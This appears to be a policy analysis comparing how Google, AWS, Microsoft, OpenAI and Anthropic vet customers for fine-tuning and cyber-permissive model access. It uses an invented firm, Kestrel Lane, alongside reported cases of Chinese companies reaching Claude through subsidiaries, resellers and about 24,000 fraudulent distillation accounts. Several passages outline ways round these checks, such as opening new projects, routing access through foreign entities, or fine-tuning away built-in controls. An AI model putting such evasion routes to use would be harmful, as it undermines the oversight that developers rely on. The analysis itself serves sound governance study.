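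Under Google's December 2025 guide, every project had a quota of at least one tuning job at a time. Customers had to request more only if they wanted to run several at once, so the quota limited capacity rather than vetting customers. In *Can non-enterprise users still access gemini, nano banana, and veo models*, a solo developer describes fine-tuning Gemini from a personal Gmail account. Google may have checked the developer's payment details when the account opened, but it evidently didn't require a registered company.

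Google seems to have restricted tuning of newer models before their general release. *Allowlist request* describes a customer who, in June 2026, could use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but couldn't find it among the models available for tuning. The customer believed that Google was limiting access during a preview, and offered a project ID, confirmation of billing and a description of the intended product, a real-time interview tool. Google announced general availability four months later. This resembles AWS's handling of Claude 3 Haiku, where customers had to apply during the preview but not afterwards.

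It is harder to tell whether Google screens the training data and the tuned model. Its instructions include no safety scan of the training file. They offer an optional test after training, which in the example scores how fluent the model's answers are. Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, tell customers that they test tuned models for harmful answers and block those that fail.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the safeguards of eight developers. It recorded that "safety mitigations are in place" for fine-tuning both Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini, but did not describe them. For Gemini, it appears to have relied on Google's page about safety settings for the Gemini API, a separate platform. Those settings filter ordinary requests, so the comparison is weak evidence that Google Cloud screens training data, though it may well do so.

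Google has said more about monitoring customers after they gain access. Since November 2026, businesses that build products on Gemini have been able to attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests. If one user breaks the rules, Google can act against that user rather than shutting down the whole project. This matters for companies that resell access to Gemini, because their customers may never deal with Google directly. Google's announcement covers Gemini requests in general and doesn't mention tuned models.

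### When the developer also runs the cloud

Google develops Gemini and runs the cloud on which customers fine-tune it, so it has the contract, the account details and the usage logs. It can remove a fine-tuning customer without another company's consent and investigate the reason without a data-sharing agreement. With Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic built the model and required the form, while AWS ran the training and kept the customer's data.

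One part of Google may not know that another part has refused a customer. Google also sells ordinary access through the Gemini API, which, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, isn't a Google Cloud product and has its own terms of service. A customer suspended from one platform might therefore try the other, and Google would notice only if it matched the two accounts. It could do this much more easily than two separate companies could, but its guides to Gemini models and tuning don't mention doing so.

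The Gemini API doesn't provide a second route to fine-tuning. An April 2026 copy of Google's software guide, hosted by Mintlify, states that tuning is available only on Vertex AI, and the gemini-ex library has the same restriction. Neither source is an official Google page, but Google's announcements of Gemini 3 tuning also concern only the cloud platform.

Google can require approval for models it considers sensitive. For example, customers must be on an allowlist to use the cyber versions of Gemini 4, which Google reserves for defensive security work. That allowlist covers ordinary access, and Google hasn't announced a similar one for tuning the Flash models. Because Google owns both the models and the cloud platform, it could vet fine-tuning customers thoroughly, but its published process makes little use of that ability.

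### Moving to another developer's model

A seller's decision to restrict fine-tuning is more effective when no other company offers it for the same model. When AWS stopped new jobs on Claude 3 Haiku, customers could not get managed fine-tuning of Claude from any other company. When OpenAI barred new fine-tuning customers two months later, Microsoft was still accepting them for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A sole seller can also tighten its rules without losing customers to a rival that sells the same model, so it has less reason to keep its checks light.

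But a sole seller that asks few questions will refuse few customers, and those it refuses may be able to apply again. On Google Cloud, reapplying could be as simple as starting a new project, since each project came with its own tuning quota. Google may link projects that share an owner or payment card. Without such a link, a customer could exploit gaps in one seller's records much as it could exploit differences between two sellers.

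Customers can also choose another model. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models that customers could fine-tune. An organisation that AWS had refused at the time could have applied to OpenAI or Google for a more capable model, or downloaded open weights from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Only Anthropic's models required the first-time-use form, so a customer blocked at that stage could have tried to fine-tune Meta's Llama or Amazon's Nova on Bedrock from the same AWS account. As of December 2026, that choice is narrower because every Llama model on AWS's July list has become legacy or reached the end of its life, though the Nova text models on the list have not. Customers can also tune Llama 3.1 on Google Cloud, according to its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

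Switching models often takes little work. AWS and Google both accept training examples as text files with one example per line, so a customer may only need to reformat the file. A business that has built a product around Claude's style would have more work, because it would need to test the new model and perhaps rewrite its instructions. Someone who wants a model to help with a crime is probably less attached to one developer's style, and needs only a model that is capable enough and will comply after tuning.

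The new seller may also be stricter. If Kestrel Lane moved from Bedrock to Microsoft, the threats quoted in its reports could fail Microsoft's data screening, a step AWS didn't describe for Claude 3 Haiku. On Google Cloud, it could submit the same 400 reports to tune Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is within the 100 to 500 examples Google recommends as a minimum. Google's published steps don't require the firm to explain why the reports contain attack code.

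## Anthropic's cyber verification across cloud platforms

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers access to Claude with some of its cyber safeguards relaxed. It covers only ordinary use of Claude, and approved customers can't fine-tune the model. The programme is still relevant to fine-tuning because Anthropic uses it to apply one vetting decision on several clouds. OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Google don't describe anything similar in their fine-tuning guides.

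Anthropic's cyber safeguards automatically block requests that resemble cyberattacks. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the blocked requests into two groups. Anthropic blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft even from approved customers. It also blocks "dual use" work, which both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but it can lift that block for approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced frequent refusals from several companies' models.

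### From one cloud to all of them

In July, customers could apply for Anthropic's cyber verification programme if they bought Claude directly from Anthropic or through Microsoft Foundry. Some coding tools and other apps built on Claude also took part. Customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI couldn't join. In August, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* included a setting for the programme but stated that Google Cloud didn't support it.

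Anthropic opened the programme to customers on the other clouds in October, although it still restricts those on Bedrock. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are marked as updated on 6 October 2026. They cover a model, Mythos 5.2, that is not in the update note for that date, so Anthropic may have edited the rules later without changing the date.

The October rules replaced a single level of access with three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits. It is open only to organisations, each with up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier with the US government.

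Anthropic asks much more of these customers than Microsoft or Google asks of most fine-tuning customers. An organisation must give its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying needs a physical government ID. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show professional standing, for example through a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

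Kestrel Lane, the invented twelve-person security firm, could use a separate route for smaller testing firms. It would need a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. It would also have to attest to security controls, including background checks and company-controlled devices.

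Even then, Kestrel Lane couldn't use its new access for its main business, testing other people's systems, because Anthropic by default approves customers only for work on their own. It would need a second approval for a "managed service", in which its staff operate Claude and the client receives only a finished report. If it served clients without this approval, Anthropic could remove it from the programme.

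### How a customer links a cloud account

A cloud customer starts by creating a free Anthropic account, even if it buys Claude only from Google or Microsoft. An administrator must then use Anthropic's Verification Portal to prove that the customer controls the cloud account where it wants the relaxed safeguards. On AWS, the administrator enters the 12-digit account number and creates a "verification role", a set of permissions inside the account. On Google Cloud, the administrator enters a project ID and runs a command that the portal displays. Microsoft customers must first deploy a Claude model, then enter their Azure identifiers and run a similar set of commands.

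This is stronger evidence than Anthropic collected in July, when Foundry customers entered their Azure identifiers on a form. Unless Anthropic checked those identifiers in some other way, anyone who had seen them could have entered them. Proof of control still doesn't establish ownership, so an outside contractor with administrative rights over a client's account could presumably pass the same test.

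After linking the account, the customer applies to Anthropic for a tier. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. If an applicant asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application.

To relax the safeguards on a linked cloud account, an approved customer must still return to the portal and switch on its tier for that account. Some channels require further steps.

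| Channel | Before applying | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Console (API) and Enterprise, bought from Anthropic | Billing or a paid plan | Assign the tier to chosen workspaces or staff roles |
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, bought from Anthropic | A paid plan | Nothing; Defense Access starts automatically |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Link the AWS account | Switch on the tier |
| Claude Platform on Google Cloud | Link the project | Switch on the tier |
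| Google Cloud Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Link the project | Switch on the tier, accept Google's addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Deploy a Claude model and link the Azure subscription | Switch on the tier |
| Amazon Bedrock | Hold an exemption from data retention and link the AWS account | Switch on the tier |
| Other companies' platforms | Get an enrolment link from the platform | Switch on the tier; no Specialized Access |

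Customers can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, and can add more after approval without applying again. They have to link each one individually, whereas Bedrock's first-time-use form lets a group of AWS accounts inherit access from a single submission. Approval applies to one Anthropic organisation, so a company whose research department has its own Anthropic organisation would have to apply for that department separately.

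Access to Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted line of models, takes longer. Cloud customers get it about five business days after approval, and those with a committed Anthropic contract must first complete another form and accept an offer in the cloud provider's marketplace.

### Google's addendum and the shared logs

Customers on Google's Agent Platform must accept Google's monitoring as well as Anthropic's vetting. Customers who agree to Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* instruct Google to store their prompts and the model's answers outside their accounts for up to 30 days. Google may analyse this data with automated tools and, where necessary, have authorised staff read it, but only to check that customers are using the model safely and within the rules. The addendum overrides privacy choices they made earlier.

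Customers must accept the terms separately for each project. A company that resells these models must put equivalent obligations in its customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them, so the monitoring terms also apply to buyers who may never deal with Google directly.

The customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic, separately for each model and location it uses. In August, Google described only its own automated investigation of the logs. By November, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* also listed the models' developers as investigators. Google can suspend a customer for serious abuse even if Anthropic has approved that customer, and Anthropic can withdraw its approval. Neither company says whether it would tell the other about a suspension or withdrawal.

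These terms apply to Claude Opus and Sonnet only when customers use the models under the Cyber Verification Program. Approved customers therefore give up some privacy in return for fewer blocked requests, while other customers of the same models stay under Google's normal monitoring rules.

Google is less demanding about its own cyber model. It may log prompts and answers for the "cyber permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, but the logs stay inside the customer's environment. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review by default. A large bank with such an agreement could use Google's model for security work without anyone at Google reading its prompts. The bank would need an Anthropic-approved exemption to get similar treatment for Claude on the same platform.

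### Why Bedrock remains restricted

By default, Anthropic requires human review of the safety flags that its automated checks raise on customers in the programme. Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support this review, so the programme is open on Bedrock only to organisations already exempt from Anthropic's data retention rules.

AWS has said that its staff review some traffic to Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, so Bedrock does have some human review. This presumably falls short of what the programme requires, but neither company explains the difference.

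The exemption comes from a separate Anthropic policy. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required data retention for some of its most capable models, including when customers use them through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry. It has let selected organisations use Fable without retention. On Bedrock, Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards only for customers whose prompts it has agreed not to keep. This would make sense if Anthropic reserves the exemption for organisations it already trusts, but it means an applicant on Bedrock needs two approvals from Anthropic, one for cyber access and one for the exemption from data retention.

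Anthropic intends to replace these exemptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised a phased rollout from autumn 2026 and described working on the design with more than 100 customers and the three big cloud providers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers will be able to choose fully automated review and will get equivalent controls whether they buy from Anthropic or a cloud partner. Automated review could remove the obstacle on Bedrock because it needs no human reviewer. Anthropic's October rules still describe the system as unavailable, and the sign-up form doesn't guarantee access.

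Kestrel Lane is probably too small to have an exemption, so its approval would have no effect on Bedrock. The firm could instead link the same AWS account to Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs itself. Anthropic can watch the firm more closely there, and the checks would be no lighter.

Anthropic could have made its admission rules the same on every cloud by switching on Red Team Access for every approved customer on Bedrock. It would still not have had the same control on each cloud, because monitoring differs and vetting can't predict what an approved customer's staff will do later. If an employee of an approved firm began attacking a stranger's network through Anthropic's own platform, a reviewer could read the flagged requests and cut the firm off. On Bedrock, the same requests might raise a flag that no human reviewer could follow up.

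OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit on its own vetting. It tells applicants in its *Request Daybreak Access* form that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that it combines them with other safeguards.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a more general reason why customer checks are hard to extend to ordinary access. Checks on those who train large models typically deal with identifiable customers who commit to long computing jobs, whereas requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing models in use and found commercial technology for 15, but concluded that they work only if the company running the model cooperates. On Bedrock that company is AWS, so Anthropic can't supply the missing review alone.

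Hosted fine-tuning is easier to check at the start, since one account submits a file and waits for a result, but monitoring may matter even more afterwards. Ansari argues that fine-tuning removes controls built into the model but can leave controls on the surrounding platform intact. A developer that let several clouds fine-tune its model would therefore need to compare their monitoring as well as their application forms. Anthropic's programme doesn't include fine-tuning, so it can't be used to test this.

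### What happens after a refusal

Declined applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends this mainly if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence, and suggests checking that they used the right account. In the meantime, they keep their ordinary access to Claude and any tier they did receive.

In an earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organisation access, including that its main business has little to do with defence or that Anthropic can't confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are judgements about risk, and better identity documents wouldn't change them. But Anthropic doesn't set a longer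 wait for applicants it refuses on these grounds.

Anthropic doesn't say that it tells AWS, Google or Microsoft about a refusal. It may not need to for the programme itself, because it controls the tiers on all the linked clouds and a refused customer can't get one on any of them. But a cloud provider that wasn't told would have no warning if the same customer asked for something else, such as fine-tuning another developer's model.

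The customer could also start again with a new Anthropic account, which is free. Anthropic could compare the company's registration number and the linked cloud account's number with those from the first attempt, but it doesn't say whether it does. The customer might open a new cloud account too, but registering a new company would take more effort, and a small testing firm seeking Red Team Access would also have to wait a year.

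A single decision also makes mistakes more serious, because no other seller of Claude can correct them. In July, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and gave them an appeal form. The October rules let applicants reapply but don't mention an appeal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described how AI companies, by choosing who gets the most capable cyber models, help decide which defenders can compete. If Anthropic wrongly refused Kestrel Lane, moving from Foundry to Google Cloud wouldn't help. The firm would have to persuade Anthropic or go to another developer.

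### Whether OpenAI's approval carries to other clouds

OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak Access, also called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its Blue tier makes certain general models refuse defensive work less often, and its Red tier adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form and completes a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, an identity verification firm. OpenAI then runs its own checks before deciding. One approval covers the API, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, when an organisation gets them directly from OpenAI.

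Customers need OpenAI's approval to use the Daybreak models on Bedrock, but AWS doesn't promise that this approval is sufficient. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced in August that customers could use both tiers there once OpenAI had approved them. AWS's *Daybreak Red* says they must also request access through their AWS account team. AWS states that customers can't fine-tune GPT-5.6 Cyber, the specialised model it sells under this arrangement.

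It is unclear how OpenAI and AWS match an approved organisation to its AWS account. OpenAI defines a customer's approved credentials as its OpenAI organisation ID, API keys and named users, and doesn't mention AWS account numbers. Customers on Bedrock are covered by a separate services agreement, but OpenAI's terms still allow it to suspend them. Anthropic publishes a procedure for proving control of a cloud account, while OpenAI sends customers to an AWS account team, whose checks aren't public.

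Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says that a Daybreak approval carries over to Azure. OpenAI's onboarding guide and contract terms both specifically cover Bedrock but don't mention Azure. When Microsoft began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first admitted customers through its own process, which Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* called the "Microsoft Foundry Limited Access Program". Less than two weeks later, it opened Astra to every Foundry customer. This was ordinary access to a general model, so it doesn't show how Microsoft would treat a request for OpenAI's specialised cyber models. The two companies may also have a private arrangement.

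A customer that OpenAI rejected could still apply for Microsoft's exemption from content filters, if eligible. The exemption wouldn't necessarily stop the underlying model from refusing requests, and it wouldn't give the customer access to GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI might not approve Kestrel Lane on any cloud. It lets approved customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it excludes "externally offered security services" from Daybreak and directs companies with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme. Anthropic would consider the same business as a managed service. The two developers could therefore give an applicant different answers even if neither found anything wrong with it.

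## Anthropic's ownership rule and access through clouds and rivals

Kestrel Lane is invented, but real companies have obtained AI models that a seller's rules denied them. The best-documented cases involve Chinese companies and Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Between 2024 and 2026, reporters found Chinese companies gaining access to American models through cloud resellers, foreign subsidiaries and rival developers. These cases all concern ordinary access, and none of the reports describes a customer fine-tuning a model.

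### Claude and OpenAI's models in China, 2024

VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a 2024 Reuters investigation, found AWS promoting Claude to customers in China, where Anthropic banned its use. That May, the president of AWS Greater China told a conference in Shanghai that Bedrock offered leading models, including Claude 3. AWS also published Chinese-language posts that encouraged developers to try such models, and named a Chinese gaming firm, Source Technology, as a client using Claude.

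After Reuters asked about the posts, AWS added a note to dozens of them saying that some services weren't available in its Chinese cloud regions. It deleted several others, including the one about Source Technology, without giving a reason. AWS told Reuters that Anthropic's licence covered Bedrock customers and prohibited access to Claude in China, both on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own platform.

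Anthropic confirmed the ban but said that a subsidiary of a Chinese company could use Claude if the subsidiary itself was in a country Anthropic supported. Source Technology could have used Claude from an office abroad, so it may have done nothing wrong. Reuters showed that AWS's marketing conflicted with the licence, but not that a particular client broke it.

Sichuan University said in an April 2024 tender that it was buying 40 million Azure OpenAI tokens for a generative AI platform, and a procurement document from May named a local company as the supplier. OpenAI replied that it didn't support its own services in China and that Azure OpenAI ran under Microsoft's policies. Microsoft didn't respond.

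Someone had presumably passed the use-case review that Microsoft still required in 2024, but the university bought its tokens from an intermediary, so Microsoft may not have known who would use them. OpenAI's answer implies that even if Microsoft had known, OpenAI's rule on China wouldn't have determined whether the university got access. OpenAI wouldn't have sold its models to the university directly, but the university could get them from a reseller with a different policy.

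Tenders record what an organisation plans to buy, so they are imperfect evidence of what it bought. Reuters reviewed more than 50 tenders and found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted US technology or cloud services. One of them, a research institute that had named AWS in its tender, said it never made the purchase.

### The ownership rule

Anthropic withdrew its exception for subsidiaries on 4 September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled through ownership from places where Anthropic doesn't sell its products, wherever they operate. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help develop competing models.

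If the foreign fund that owns a third of Kestrel Lane were based in Shanghai, the firm would pass the 50% test. It could still fail the broader test if the fund controlled it in another way, such as through a right to appoint most of its directors. Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose a Shanghai company owned 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owned 60% of Kestrel Lane. Multiplying the shares gives the Shanghai company only 36%, but it controls the holding company, which controls Kestrel Lane. Anthropic's emphasis on control suggests it would bar the firm, though its announcement doesn't explain how to calculate ownership through a chain of companies.

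The Decoder reported that the rule covers cloud customers as well as those who buy directly. Anthropic also makes its policy on supported countries part of its commercial terms, so a customer who ignores it breaks a contract. But a seller can enforce an ownership rule only if it knows who the owners are, and neither of the forms for Claude customers on AWS includes a question about ownership. Anthropic could look owners up in company registers or commercial databases, but it didn't describe any check of this kind when it announced the rule.

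An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company would lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" because of the rule, according to *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, an AFP story published by RTÉ. The executive also accepted that some of the business would go to rivals (Hughes, 2025, *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups*). To estimate the loss, Anthropic must have had some idea of which customers had Chinese owners, even though its sign-up forms had no question about ownership.

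Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked at international firms in China, told AFP that no major US AI company had publicly imposed such a ban before. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because many Chinese groups already preferred AI from their own country.

### Access to Claude after the ban

Ten months later, the Financial Times found that some Chinese companies still used Claude. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), Ant Financial gave its employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries that used cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

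According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter and, for the reimbursements, on five ByteDance employees. Although anonymous, five employees describing the same expenses scheme are fairly strong evidence. The reports of access through Azure have less detail. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian account of the article, adds that companies registered in Singapore bought access on Azure and that staff in mainland China then used it over internal company networks. Neither account includes the names of those companies or how much they used Claude.

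It's also unclear whether they turned to Azure because Anthropic had refused them. Some may have known about the ban and never applied to Anthropic, and others may have already been Azure customers and added Claude. The Financial Times established that barred companies got Claude through a cloud reseller, but not that any of them had first failed a check elsewhere.

Vetting may fail in direct sales as well as through resellers. Ant had corporate Claude accounts, which it presumably bought from Anthropic itself. If so, a company that Anthropic had barred was able to buy access directly, probably because its Singapore entity looked like a local business.

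Anthropic told the Financial Times that no other major developer restricted sales to Chinese-controlled companies registered abroad, and that it kept updating its systems for detecting them. It had started monitoring accounts for signs that the users were in China and was acting against services that relayed requests through overseas accounts. The ownership rule also bars Chinese-owned subsidiaries whose staff actually work in Singapore, which this monitoring might miss because it relies on how people use Claude.

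Some of this monitoring was contentious. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users based in China or linked to a Chinese lab. An Anthropic employee called the code a March 2026 experiment to prevent account abuse and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba reportedly responded by banning its employees from using the tool.

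### OpenAI and Google serve companies that Anthropic bars

About a week after its article on Claude, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed the sales, which makes the sales the firmest evidence that companies barred by one developer can buy from another.

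OpenAI said it blocked direct access from mainland China but allowed some Chinese-owned companies to use its services in places where it could enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. Google said it offered its tools in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It conceded that geographical limits do little to stop a determined user. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent didn't respond.

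The sales were legal. US rules restricted access to certain models but didn't generally stop companies from selling AI software to Chinese-owned firms, even those on the Pentagon's list. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* gives GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable as examples of restricted models. Fable's inclusion is puzzling because the government had lifted its export controls on Fable 5 ten days before the Financial Times published its report.

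In both the Ant and Google cases, a Chinese company used its Singapore subsidiary to get an American model, but the cases differ in which rules, if any, the parties broke.

| What happened | US law | Seller's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sichuan University bought OpenAI tokens on Azure (2024) | No violation, on Reuters' account of the rules | OpenAI didn't support China; Microsoft's policies applied |
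| Subsidiaries of Chinese companies used Claude in supported countries (before September 2025) | No violation reported | Anthropic allowed it |
| Ant's staff used Claude through accounts linked to Singapore (reported July 2026) | No violation reported | Breach of Anthropic's terms |
| OpenAI and Google served Singapore subsidiaries of three Chinese companies (reported July 2026) | Legal | Both sellers allowed it |

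Anthropic's rule clearly covers Ant, so Ant's use of Claude was a breach that Anthropic failed to prevent. Anthropic can close the accounts, but the government has no offence to prosecute. In the other July case, OpenAI and Google knew who their customers were and chose to serve them, so their vetting hadn't failed. A more thorough identity check would only have confirmed what they already knew.

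Whether those sales exploited a loophole depends on what the law was meant to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the Financial Times that Chinese companies should not be able to use the most advanced models from any location. By that standard, selling to a Singapore subsidiary defeats the purpose of export controls. OpenAI says it can judge customers by their conduct. As an example, it said that in June 2026 it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and had reported them to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI revealed this only after the Financial Times contacted it.

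Alibaba is the closest thing to a documented case of one seller removing a customer and another keeping it. By July, Anthropic had barred Alibaba because of its ownership, OpenAI had suspended some of Alibaba's users over their conduct, and Google was supplying its Singapore subsidiary. But nothing suggests that Alibaba went to Google because of OpenAI's suspension, and it may have been Google's customer long before. It is also unclear whether the suspended users belonged to the same subsidiary. Google might also have known about the suspension and decided that it didn't justify refusing service.

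### Accounts spread across several platforms

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of hiding their identities and using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the commercial services supplying such access spread their accounts across Anthropic's platform and other companies' clouds, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

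If Anthropic is right, banning an account on one channel did little unless sellers on the other channels could recognise the same customer. Anthropic said that in some cases its partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it identify who was responsible. It also said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. Anthropic would need such help on a service like Bedrock, where it can't see customers' prompts.

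These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic didn't break down the accounts by platform, so it's impossible to tell what share of the traffic went through the clouds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes sceptical commentators online who pointed to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, including a case over scraping Reddit content. Those accusations about data collection have little bearing on whether the accounts existed.

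Anthropic later told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. Alibaba hadn't commented on the allegation by the time of the July reports. Asking about owners on a sign-up form would probably not help in such cases, because the person filling it in would lie.

### The June 2026 restriction

A US government order in June 2026 tested how much Anthropic knew about its users. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models that shared the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend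 access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Fortune (2026) that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. Sellers therefore had little reason to collect users' nationalities. They generally record facts about the organisation that signs the contract, such as its name and country, but a company based in Chicago may employ people from a dozen countries.

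Even the stricter checks that some sellers use would not have been enough. OpenAI's organisation verification, for example, asks for one person's identity document. If Kestrel Lane's director had shown Anthropic her passport, the company would still not have known the other eleven employees' nationalities. If the firm had then built Fable into a tool for its clients, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationalities of the clients' staff too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to businesses, warned that the restriction could extend to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the models. It also told companies to check whether other platforms were still routing requests to the models.

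Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic kept prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. A reviewer investigating an attack could have looked up what a customer had asked a week earlier, but not whether the person who asked was American. Stored conversations help with monitoring for abuse after access begins, but the order required a decision about each user before the model answered.

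The order also divided customers differently from Anthropic's ownership rule. As Anthropic described it, the order cut off a Japanese engineer at an American bank, though the ownership rule allowed the bank as a customer. An American working for a Chinese-owned company in Singapore was allowed under the order, but the ownership rule barred the company. A seller applying both rules would need to know who owned the customer and the nationality of each user.

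Anthropic could restore access sooner where the customers were few and known. On 26 June, the government allowed it to bring back Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Fable 5 had to wait until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, so it had evidently withdrawn the model there too. Anthropic's explanation covers only its own ability to check nationality. The cloud providers may have held more information about some customers, but Anthropic didn't keep Fable available on any of the three clouds for users the provider could confirm were American.

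The government's reasons are disputed. Anthropic said officials had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that much weaker models could do everything in the report. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

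A vetting failure may also have contributed to the order. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) repeats a claim by one unnamed source, first reported by Semafor, that officials suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos 5. If the suspicion was correct, someone got past the checks on a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Nobody has publicly confirmed the claim, and Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't mention it.

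### From ordinary access to fine-tuning

None of these cases involves one seller refusing an applicant fine-tuning and another allowing it. The companies wanted to use finished models, often for programming. Distillation does involve training, but the customer trains a separate model on Claude's answers. Anthropic never receives a training file for that model, and Claude doesn't change.

The cases are still relevant because a working cloud account is most of what a customer needs to fine-tune Gemini Flash models on Google Cloud or GPT-4.1 on Microsoft Foundry. A company that opened an account through a Singapore subsidiary would therefore have passed the main check for fine-tuning. Google has confirmed that it sells AI services to such subsidiaries. It hasn't disclosed whether any of them have fine-tuned a model, but nothing in its published tuning process would stop them.

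Fine-tuning Claude on Bedrock is a more direct test of the ownership rule. AWS accepted new fine-tuning jobs for Claude 3 Haiku until 10 March 2026, about six months after Anthropic introduced the rule. During that time, a majority Chinese-owned company would have broken Anthropic's terms by fine-tuning the model there. A company may have done so unnoticed, or AWS may have caught some that tried.

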